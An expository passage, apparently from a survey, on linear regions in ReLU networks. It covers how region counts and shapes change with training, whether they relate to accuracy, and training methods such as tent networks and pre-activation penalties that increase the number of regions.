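In reinforcement learning, a network called a policy receives the state of its surroundings and chooses an action, and training favours actions that lead to rewards. Smaller regions would allow finer control, so regions might multiply along the states that the policy visits often. Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues tested this in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) on four simulated movement tasks, including one with a running two-legged figure. They trained 18 network designs with 32 to 192 neurons in one to four layers, using five random seeds each.

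The change in density during training depended on the path along which it was measured. Along the final policy's path, the number of region boundaries rose by about 50 per cent. Along the path the policy was taking at each stage of training, the density fell, because the policy crossed more boundaries as it learned to move but its path through the space of states grew proportionally more. Along lines through the origin, the density showed no overall change and stayed near one crossing per neuron.

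Even the 50 per cent increase was not specific to the states that mattered, since the density was in the same range along paths of random actions, which the policy had no reason to handle well. When Cohan and colleagues divided the density by the number of neurons, they found only a small additional increase in deeper networks. They conclude that the policies improved mainly by adjusting the functions on their regions, not by adding many more regions where they were needed.

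The density also varied with the learning method. With another reinforcement learning algorithm, it started high, dropped quickly and then rose. When networks learned by imitating a trained policy, it did not increase overall. Cohan and colleagues suggest that the order in which a network receives its data could explain this, but different initial weights could too.

### The shape of regions

Two networks with the same number of regions can divide the input space differently, so Fan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Simple Polytopes*, counted the faces of each activation region. Each region is a polytope, a convex region with flat faces. A region can have at most one face per neuron, and specially chosen weights can reach that maximum. Regions in networks with random weights had far fewer faces. With three inputs and four layers of 40 neurons, the most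 common regions under one initialisation had four to ten faces.

The regions stayed fairly simple after training. Fan and colleagues trained a network with two layers of 20 neurons to predict which COVID-19 patients were at high risk. During training, the number of regions fell and regions with 10 to 13 faces became more common, but none had more than 22 faces. In a convolutional network trained on MNIST, they estimated that the regions around 200 random-noise images had an average of 1,677 faces, out of a possible 26,796.

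Geometry explains much of this simplicity. In a single layer with two inputs, each neuron contributes a line, which the other lines cut into pieces. Each piece is a side of two regions. With 96 neurons, each line has 96 pieces, so the 4,657 regions have 2 · 96 · 96 = 18,432 sides in total, an average of 3.96 per region. With d inputs, the average approaches 2d as the number of neurons grows. For the 784 inputs of an MNIST image, 2d is 1,568, close to the 1,677 that Fan and colleagues found, although their network had several layers.

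With two inputs, regions have at most four sides on average, whatever the network's depth. Starting from a square, each new cut splits one polygon in two and adds at most four sides to the total. This bound holds for every choice of weights, including those that give a [32, 32, 32] network 34,668,544 regions, so a low average in the plane can't distinguish a simple trained function from an intricately folded one.

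### Do more regions make a better model?

The same planar limit helps explain some results in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (Muthivhi and van Zyl, 2026), which compared seven training methods. The regions averaged between 3.52 and 3.57 sides under every method, whether or not the network was accurate, while the number of regions varied much more.

Three of the methods use labels. The other four are self-supervised, meaning they learn to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same unlabelled image. SimCLR and MoCo also push the outputs for different images apart, while SimSiam and BYOL do not. For each data set, all methods trained the same basic network for 100 epochs. Muthivhi and van Zyl then counted the exact number of regions on part of a plane through three images from different classes.

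| Method | Uses labels | Accuracy, MNIST | Regions, MNIST | Accuracy, FashionMNIST | Regions, FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | yes | 88.0% | 12,817 | 80.1% | 78,178 |
| Triplet loss | yes | 85.3% | 7,365 | 82.0% | 41,413 |
| SupCon | yes | 85.6% | 11,349 | 80.7% | 40,988 |
| SimCLR | no | 83.5% | 4,297 | 75.7% | 8,080 |
| MoCo | no | 66.4% | 8,731 | 70.9% | 35,996 |
| SimSiam | no | 79.2% | 3,653 | 75.2% | 10,731 |
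| BYOL | no | 67.7% | 3,730 | 76.4% | 20,946 |

Muthivhi and van Zyl emphasise that self-supervised networks need fewer regions for comparable accuracy. At about 83.5 per cent accuracy on MNIST, the self-supervised method SimCLR had 4,297 regions and the supervised method SupCon had about 7,200. But across all seven methods, those with more regions tended to be more accurate. The rank correlation is about 0.6 on both data sets, which is weak evidence from so few methods. MoCo is the clearest exception, with twice as many regions as SimCLR on MNIST and much lower accuracy. All the MNIST accuracies are also low, since Hanin and Rolnick's simple networks reached at least 95 per cent.

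Losing most regions can be a sign of failure. Muthivhi and van Zyl removed a part of SimSiam that normally stops it from giving every image the same output. Within about 150 steps, the network had only 5 per cent of its initial regions. The spread of the network's outputs, which is usually watched for signs of this failure, began to shrink steadily only at about step 400.

As networks get larger, the number of regions can keep rising while accuracy gets worse and then better. Gamba and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks, a standard design for image recognition, on CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent of the labels wrong. As they widened the layers, the error on new images first rose, because the networks fitted the wrong labels in a harmful way, and then fell, a pattern known as double descent. The density of regions along paths between training images kept increasing with width, so it couldn't be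 used to distinguish harmful fits from harmless ones.

Neighbouring regions can compute almost the same affine function, so regions contribute unequally to a network's behaviour. Gamba and colleagues therefore measured absolute deviation. They plotted the network's output along a straight path between two inputs, then drew a straight line between the outputs at the two ends. The absolute deviation is the area between the two graphs. Once the networks were large enough to fit the training data, absolute deviation closely followed the test error as width increased. It was lower in networks trained on a wider variety of altered images, and higher when more labels were wrong.

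Absolute deviation can be the same for functions with very different numbers of regions. On [0, 1], the tent map has two linear pieces and the sawtooth made by composing ten tent maps has 1,024, but both start and end at zero and enclose an area of 1/2.

Novak and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from thousands of fully connected networks. They measured the number of switches between regions near the data and the average size of the gradient of the predicted class probabilities. Only the gradient size was closely related to accuracy on new images across a wide range of settings. Networks trained on random labels had larger gradients, and those trained on more varied images had smaller ones.

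The relation also changes sign during a single training run. In Humayun and colleagues' experiments, density near the data generally rose while the network was fitting its training set, then fell later while robustness improved. More regions would therefore appear better in the first period and worse in the second. Serra and colleagues found that more regions went with lower error in small MNIST networks, but they measured those networks at a single point, after 20 epochs. None of these studies varied density while holding everything else fixed, so they do not establish that the number of regions affects accuracy or robustness.

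### Large models with smooth activations

Many large language models have no linear regions to count. They often use smooth activation functions such as GELU, which resembles ReLU but has a rounded corner. Their attention layers, which combine information from different parts of a text, also multiply together quantities that depend on the input, so the output would not be piecewise affine even if every activation were a ReLU.

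In a GELU network, researchers can still count the neurons whose pre-activations change sign near a data point. A GELU curves most strongly where its pre-activation is zero, so the network's function may bend where the sign changes. The count is a rougher measure of bending than it is for ReLU, because a GELU is almost straight over a small enough interval, even one that contains zero.

Humayun and colleagues applied this count to the GELU layers of two transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In one that learned modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock), the density near the data fell as the network began to generalise. The other, a 12-layer GPT model, learned to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works. After 197 steps, the density was high close to the training points. After 372,759 steps, the dense areas had moved away from these points,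 especially in the deeper layers, and the model had become more robust to small changes in its internal representation of the text.

Another substitute is the linear mapping number, which IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, describes as the number of distinct linear computations a network actually uses. *Grokking as Simplification* reports that this number fell before networks generalised and that, while falling, it was linearly related to the error on new data. On XOR, a logical task, the number fell, rose and fell again as the network switched between two solutions that both generalised.

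Gradient size and absolute deviation don't require linear regions, so both could in principle be measured in large models too. The GPT model is much smaller than current language models and was trained on far less text, so its results are weak evidence about how the largest models behave.

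## Training methods designed to create more regions

In the small networks where researchers have counted regions, ordinary training usually changes the number by only a small factor. Several teams have therefore modified training to produce more regions. Milkert, Hyde and Laine (2025), in *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization*, restrict the weights so that every permitted setting gives exponentially many regions. Others leave the weights unrestricted and add a term to the loss that favours more regions.

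### Why gradient descent cannot follow the region count

Including the number of regions in the loss would not work, because gradient descent follows derivatives and the count stays the same under small enough changes to the weights. For example, a neuron with pre-activation x + 0.3 is on everywhere in the interval [0, 1], so it adds no breakpoint there. Lowering the bias to 0.29 still adds none. A breakpoint appears only once the bias falls below zero, and until then the derivative of the count with respect to the bias is zero.

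Milkert and colleagues describe a randomly initialised network whose first two layers add no breakpoints. Tiny changes to the slopes or biases would not make any neuron in those layers switch on or off inside the interval. They conclude that it will be hard to maximise the number of regions with gradient-based training.

The argument is about the number of regions, but ordinary training minimises the error. Reducing the error can move an idle neuron's bias until the neuron starts to switch, so training can create regions as a side effect. Qi and colleagues saw this on their learnable tasks, where the number of regions roughly doubled. But a region that doesn't exist yet has no effect on the error, so the gradient doesn't reflect the benefit of creating it.

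### Tents with movable peaks

Milkert and colleagues avoid the problem by building the doubling into the network. Each layer computes a tent whose peak can lie at any point a between 0 and 1:

T(x) = x/a for x ≤ a, and T(x) = (1 − x)/(1 − a) for x ≥ a.

Two neurons are enough to compute the tent function T(x) = ReLU(x)/a − ReLU(x − a)/(a − a²) on [0, 1], which peaks at x = a. With a = 1/2, this is the ordinary tent map. Each layer has its own value of a and applies its tent function to the previous layer's output.

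As in the sawtooth, each layer doubles the number of pieces, so a network of depth d always has 2^d pieces. Moving the peaks changes only the widths of the pieces. Each new tent splits every existing piece at the point where the piece's value equals a, the position of the new tent's peak. Suppose the first peak is at 1/4 and the second at 1/2. The first tent has two pieces, which cross 1/2 at x = 1/8 and x = 5/8, so the second layer produces four pieces, of widths 1/8, 1/8, 3/8 and 3/8.

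Training adjusts the peaks instead of the raw weights. At each step, the program computes the weights from the current peaks and runs the network. It then uses the chain rule to convert derivatives with respect to the weights into derivatives with respect to the peaks.

A rapidly oscillating wave is rarely a useful output, so the network adds up the waves from all its layers. If W_i is the wave after the layer with peak a_i, starting from i = 0, the output is

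F(x) = x ± (s₀W₀(x) + s₁W₁(x) + s₂W₂(x) + …).

The curve bends downwards with the plus sign and upwards with the minus sign. This generalises Yarotsky's construction of x², in which every peak is at 1/2. Each layer also has one neuron that carries the running total and another that carries a shrinking constant, which serves as a bias so that no single weight has to be exponentially small.

### Choosing the heights of the waves

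Many choices of the scales s_i give a jagged, fractal-like curve that predicts poorly between data points. Milkert and colleagues therefore require the output to approach a curve with a continuous slope as the depth grows, which determines how each scale depends on the previous one.

At a peak of W_i, the slope of that wave jumps. The next wave has a valley at the same point, and so do all later ones, so their slopes jump in the opposite direction. The jumps cancel in the limit if

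s_i(1 − a_(i+1)) = s_(i+1) + s_(i+2)/a_(i+2) + s_(i+3)/(a_(i+2)·a_(i+3)) + …

The factors 1 − a and a appear because they are the widths of the two sides of each tent, which determine its slopes. At the peaks of the next wave, the same condition is

s_(i+1)(1 − a_(i+2)) = s_(i+2) + s_(i+3)/a_(i+3) + …

Dividing this second equation by a_(i+2) gives everything after the first term on the right of the first equation. Substituting it removes the infinite sum and leaves

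s_(i+1) = s_i(1 − a_(i+1))·a_(i+2).

If all the peaks are at 1/2, each scale is a quarter of the previous one, as in the approximation of x². In general, the scales shrink by at least a factor of four every two layers. At any finite depth, each new wave removes only part of the remaining jump in slope, so no breakpoint disappears and the output keeps all 2^d pieces.

The rule also limits which functions the network can represent. The network's output can bend in only one direction. Milkert and colleagues prove that, apart from parabolas, no function in the family has a continuous second derivative, even at unlimited depth, so the constrained network can't represent x³ exactly.

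A second phase of training removes this limit. Milkert and colleagues compute the weights from the learned peaks one last time, then train the weights directly with ordinary gradient descent. A network with one input, one output and five hidden layers of width 4 has 93 weights and biases, whereas the constrained phase adjusts only a few peaks.

The guarantee of 2^d regions ends when the second phase begins. Milkert and colleagues argue that the constrained solution lies in a neighbourhood of weights that all keep 2^d regions, but this neighbourhood can be narrow. With all peaks at 1/2, the wave that reaches the fifth layer is 1/256 high. Shifting the bias of one neuron in that layer by 0.002 would remove all 16 breakpoints it creates. The paper includes pictures of trained networks with many regions, but no region counts from after the second phase begins.

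### Results on smooth curves

Milkert and colleagues tested the method on four curves over [0, 1]: x³, x¹¹, tanh(3x) and a quarter period of a sine wave. Each network had five hidden layers of four neurons and trained for 1,000 epochs on 500 evenly spaced points. They ran every method 30 times. The table lists the lowest mean squared error from the 30 runs for each curve and the average over all runs for x³.

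| Training method | x³, best | x³, average | x¹¹, best | Sine, best | tanh(3x), best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard initialisation | 2.11 × 10^(−5) | 7.20 × 10^(−2) | 2.19 × 10^(−5) | 4.50 × 10^(−5) | 5.75 × 10^(−5) |
| RAAI initialisation | 2.14 × 10^(−5) | 3.97 × 10^(−2) | 4.40 × 10^(−5) | 3.59 × 10^(−5) | 1.09 × 10^(−5) |
| Tent initialisation, no constrained phase | 7.63 × 10^(−7) | 3.89 × 10^(−5) | 1.86 × 10^(−5) | 1.96 × 10^(−7) | 1.07 × 10^(−6) |
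| Constrained phase, free scales | 1.64 × 10^(−7) | 1.02 × 10^(−5) | 3.20 × 10^(−6) | 4.41 × 10^(−8) | 1.49 × 10^(−7) |
| Constrained phase, scaling rule | 7.86 × 10^(−8) | 5.27 × 10^(−7) | 8.86 × 10^(−7) | 5.06 × 10^(−8) | 6.82 × 10^(−8) |

On x³, the full method reduced the best error by a factor of about 270. Tent initialisation followed by normal training reduced it by a factor of 28, and the constrained phase accounted for the rest. On x¹¹, which is nearly flat and then rises steeply, tent initialisation alone made little difference. The scaling rule gave the best result on every curve except the sine, where free scales did slightly better.

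The averages for standard initialisation mostly reflect failed runs. In about half of these runs, a whole layer switched off for every input, so the output was constant and the layers before it received no gradient. The best constant approximation to x³ has an error of 0.08, close to the reported average of 0.072. RAAI, a random initialisation designed to reduce such failures, prevented most of them. The tent networks didn't fail this way, and even the best standard run had 40 times their average error on x³.

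Another test used only ten training points and measured the error at ten points between them. The lowest error on x³ was 5.65 × 10^(−6), compared with 2.41 × 10^(−4) for standard initialisation. On x¹¹ the error was only about three times smaller than with standard initialisation. Milkert and colleagues attribute the better predictions to the additional regions, which outnumber the training points.

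The shape built into the network probably matters at least as much. All four curves bend in only one direction on [0, 1], as does every constrained network, whereas the standard networks had to learn this from the data. Joining ten evenly spaced points on x³ with straight lines would give an error of about 3 × 10^(−5) midway between them. The standard network's error was larger than this, and the tent network's was smaller because it filled the gaps with a plausible curve.

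### How many pieces the errors imply

If N linear pieces of equal width join points on the curve x³, the mean squared error is about 1/(10N⁴). By this rough estimate, the best tent network's error corresponds to about 34 pieces, the best standard network's to about 8, and the error from tent initialisation without the constrained phase to about 19.

The figure of 34 is close to the 32 pieces that five layers of tents produce, but it doesn't prove that the trained network had that many, because a network can space its breakpoints unevenly and its lines can cross the curve instead of joining points on it. With the best possible placement, about 19 pieces would match the tent network and about five would match the standard one.

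A single hidden layer of 20 neurons can produce 21 pieces, so it could in principle match the best tent network with the same number of neurons. Milkert and colleagues used five layers in all their tests on curves, which is too few for exponential growth to matter much, since 2⁵ is only 32. At ten layers, the tents would produce 1,024 pieces, while a single layer with the same 40 neurons could produce at most 41.

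These experiments show that training can preserve an exponential count, because every step of the constrained phase leaves 2^d pieces at any depth. They are weaker evidence that the exponential count itself is useful. The method helps on smooth functions of one variable, but at five layers the benefit could come from better placement of a few dozen pieces.

Neither result implies that ordinary training produces exponentially many pieces. The standard networks had enough neurons to fit x³ far more accurately than they did, but gradient descent didn't find the weights needed. The tent networks started with weights that already doubled the number of pieces at each layer.

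### More inputs and image classification

For functions of several variables, Milkert and colleagues use each tent network as a block inside a larger network. Each block takes one weighted sum of the inputs and returns one number. Adding two blocks can produce a curved surface over the plane, and subtracting them can produce a curve that bends upward in some places and downward in others.

When the target function was the cube of the distance from the origin in the plane, two blocks reached an error of 3.5 × 10^(−6), compared with 1.5 × 10^(−4) for an ordinary network with five layers of eight neurons. For x³ − x, the errors were 5.5 × 10^(−7) and 8 × 10^(−6). These are again the best of 30 runs, with training switched to the ordinary method halfway through.

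Two five-layer blocks facing in different directions can divide the plane into a grid of 32 × 32 = 1,024 regions. A single layer with the same total number of neurons, 40, can produce 821. As with one input, the blocks would need more layers to produce clearly more regions than a shallow network can.

The advantage mostly disappeared on practical tasks when the networks could use all their connections. In one task, predicting the strength of concrete from eight measurements, the tent networks had a test loss of 30.1 and the standard networks 40.8 when the connections between blocks stayed at zero. With all connections available, the standard networks did slightly better, with a loss of 21.2 compared with 22.3 for the tent networks.

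Milkert and colleagues also replaced the dense layers at the end of VGG-16, an image-recognition network, and retrained it on ImageNet. The modified network was more accurate early in training, but both versions finished with similar accuracy, slightly above the 73.3 per cent originally reported for the standard version. The two networks used different learning rates, which could have affected the early difference. Switching to ordinary training halfway made no noticeable difference, although it had been critical on the curves.

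They suggest that classification may not need very precise decision boundaries. A classifier only has to put each image on the correct side of a boundary, so a small error in the boundary's position often doesn't change the classification. They add that the method may show a significant advantage only on practical-scale tasks with numerical outputs, which they leave to future work.

### Pulling region boundaries towards the data

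*Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization* (Wei, Qi and Shen, 2026) presents a method that encourages regions to form near the training data without restricting the architecture. The method replaces the region count with the size of the neurons' pre-activations, which changes smoothly with the weights. Within one region of the earlier layers, the distance from a data point to a neuron's boundary is the size of the neuron's pre-activation divided by the length of that pre-activation's gradient. If the gradient stays the same, a smaller pre-activation means a closer boundary.

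For each layer, the penalty takes the square root of the sum of the squared pre-activations, divides it by the number of neurons and averages over a batch of examples. Earlier layers get larger weights because their boundaries cut across the whole input space. In a five-layer network, the weights fall from 3.33 in the first layer to 0.67 in the last. The penalty also fades steadily to zero during training.

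In their small experiments, Wei and colleagues multiplied the total by 0.01. If every pre-activation in a [32, 32, 32, 32, 32] network were 1, the initial penalty would be about 0.018, compared with a loss of 0.69 for a two-class classifier that guesses at random. The penalty is therefore a small part of the objective at the start of training.

Wei and colleagues prove that if a neuron's pre-activation at a data point is small enough, the neuron's boundary passes through a given neighbourhood of that point. They also prove that k such boundaries create at least k + 1 regions there, provided that the boundaries don't coincide or merely touch. With two inputs, ten boundaries that each make a single straight cut give between 11 and 56 regions. These theorems guarantee more regions near the data but provide no mechanism for exponential growth with depth.

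The penalty can also shrink without moving any boundary. Halving a neuron's weights and bias halves its pre-activation and its gradient, so the distance to the boundary stays the same. Wei and colleagues therefore measured the distances in a trained network. The distances were considerably smaller with the penalty than without it, so in that experiment the penalty did more than scale down the weights.

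They counted regions exactly in networks trained on 500 random points in a square, using three random seeds. They tested a network with five layers of 32 neurons and another with residual connections (shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output), each with and without batch normalisation. The penalty raised the number of regions in all four cases. It also raised the number on the two crescents and on a five-class data set with concentric rings, where accuracy rose faster early in training.

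Wei and colleagues present their region counts only in figures, but the counts cannot be close to the maximum because their program enumerates regions one at a time. The folding construction gives a network with two inputs and five layers of 32 neurons at least 2.3 trillion regions, which is too many to list this way in practice.

Wei and colleagues trained three convolutional networks and ViT-B/16, a transformer for images, on ImageNet. With the penalty, all four were more accurate early in training, and their final accuracy was comparable or slightly higher. They did not count regions in these networks, so the experiment can't link the early lead to region counts. The transformer has smooth activations and no linear regions, yet it improved in the same way. Keeping pre-activations small may simply make early training steps more effective.

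Keeping the penalty at full strength throughout training lowered the final accuracy. This fits the decline in region density near the data late in training, which a permanent penalty would oppose. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* links that decline to greater robustness.

### Common settings that change the count

Some standard training techniques also change the number of regions, though they were designed for other purposes. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) compares networks trained to approximate functions of two variables, with one to ten hidden layers of 25 or 50 neurons. On one of these functions, dropout multiplied the number of regions by 4.1 on average when it switched off 10 per cent of the neurons, and by 3.5 when it switched off 20 per cent.

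A penalty on the absolute size of the weights instead reduced the number of regions. At the strongest setting, networks had 28% as many regions as those trained without the penalty, and they were less accurate. At the two weakest settings, the number of regions barely changed.

The increase from dropout is moderate. With two inputs, the number of regions in a random network grows roughly with the square of the number of neurons, so doubling the neurons would also multiply the count by about four. To produce exponential growth, a method would need to increase the count by a larger factor in deeper networks, and an average over many depths can't show whether that happened.

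### Separating the activation patterns of images

In *Unsupervised Representation Learning via Neural Activation Coding*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2021) train a network on unlabelled images so that different images produce very different activation patterns. They consider only the last layer, whose 128 units each contribute one binary digit to a code for the image. During training, a simulated noisy channel flips each digit with a fixed probability, and the loss is lower when the noisy code still identifies the image. This favours codes that differ in many digits, because they are easier to tell apart after some digits have flipped.

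If two images have codes that differ in 40 places, any path between them crosses the boundaries of at least 40 units. Pushing the codes apart therefore puts more boundaries between the images, but it doesn't necessarily put more images in separate regions, since they may all have been in separate regions already. The number of occupied regions also can't exceed the number of images.

Like the region count, the codes don't respond to small changes in the weights, because their digits are binary. Park and colleagues replace each digit during training with the tanh of the pre-activation, a smooth function that runs from −1 to 1. This gives gradient descent a slope to follow even before a unit switches.

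To test the result, they froze the network and trained a linear classifier on its output. The classifier's accuracy was 93.9 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.8 for SimCLR, and 65.0 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 66.6 for SimCLR. The gain was larger when they used the codes to search for similar images in CIFAR-10, a task that uses the separation between codes directly. The average precision was 40.5 per cent, compared with 34.2 for SimCLR.

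The evidence that the method adds regions is two pictures of one small network, with two layers of four neurons, before and after training. The method's loss also resembles SimCLR's, since both push the outputs for different images apart. The differences in accuracy could therefore come from other details of the loss, such as leaving out SimCLR's rescaling of the outputs.

### Rewarding folds

A penalty could also target folding itself, which is how the deep constructions obtain exponentially many regions. Lewandowski, Heinzl and colleagues (2025), in *The Space Between*, propose one based on the activation patterns along a straight path between two inputs. They compare the total number of switches along the path with the largest number of neurons that ever differ from their starting state:

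folding = 1 − (largest difference from the start) / (total number of switches).

If every neuron switches at most once, the two numbers are equal and the measure is zero. It rises when neurons switch back and forth. Along the interval from 0 to 1, the ten-fold sawtooth has 1,023 switches but only ten neurons that switch, so its folding measure is 1 − 10/1,023, or about 0.99. The measure is always zero for a single hidden layer, however wide, because each neuron can switch only once on a straight path.

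The proposed penalty averages this measure over pairs of inputs from different classes and adds λ/(1 + average)² to the loss, where λ sets the penalty's strength. Lewandowski and colleagues motivate it with an earlier observation that folding increased with depth in networks that generalised well. They have not tested the penalty, and this correlation doesn't establish that more folding would improve a network.

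As written, the penalty would also barely guide gradient descent, because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Lewandowski and colleagues replace the maximum in the formula with a smooth approximation, but its inputs are still counts of switched neurons, which don't change under small changes to the weights. A workable version would need to smooth the activation patterns themselves, as Park and colleagues do with tanh.
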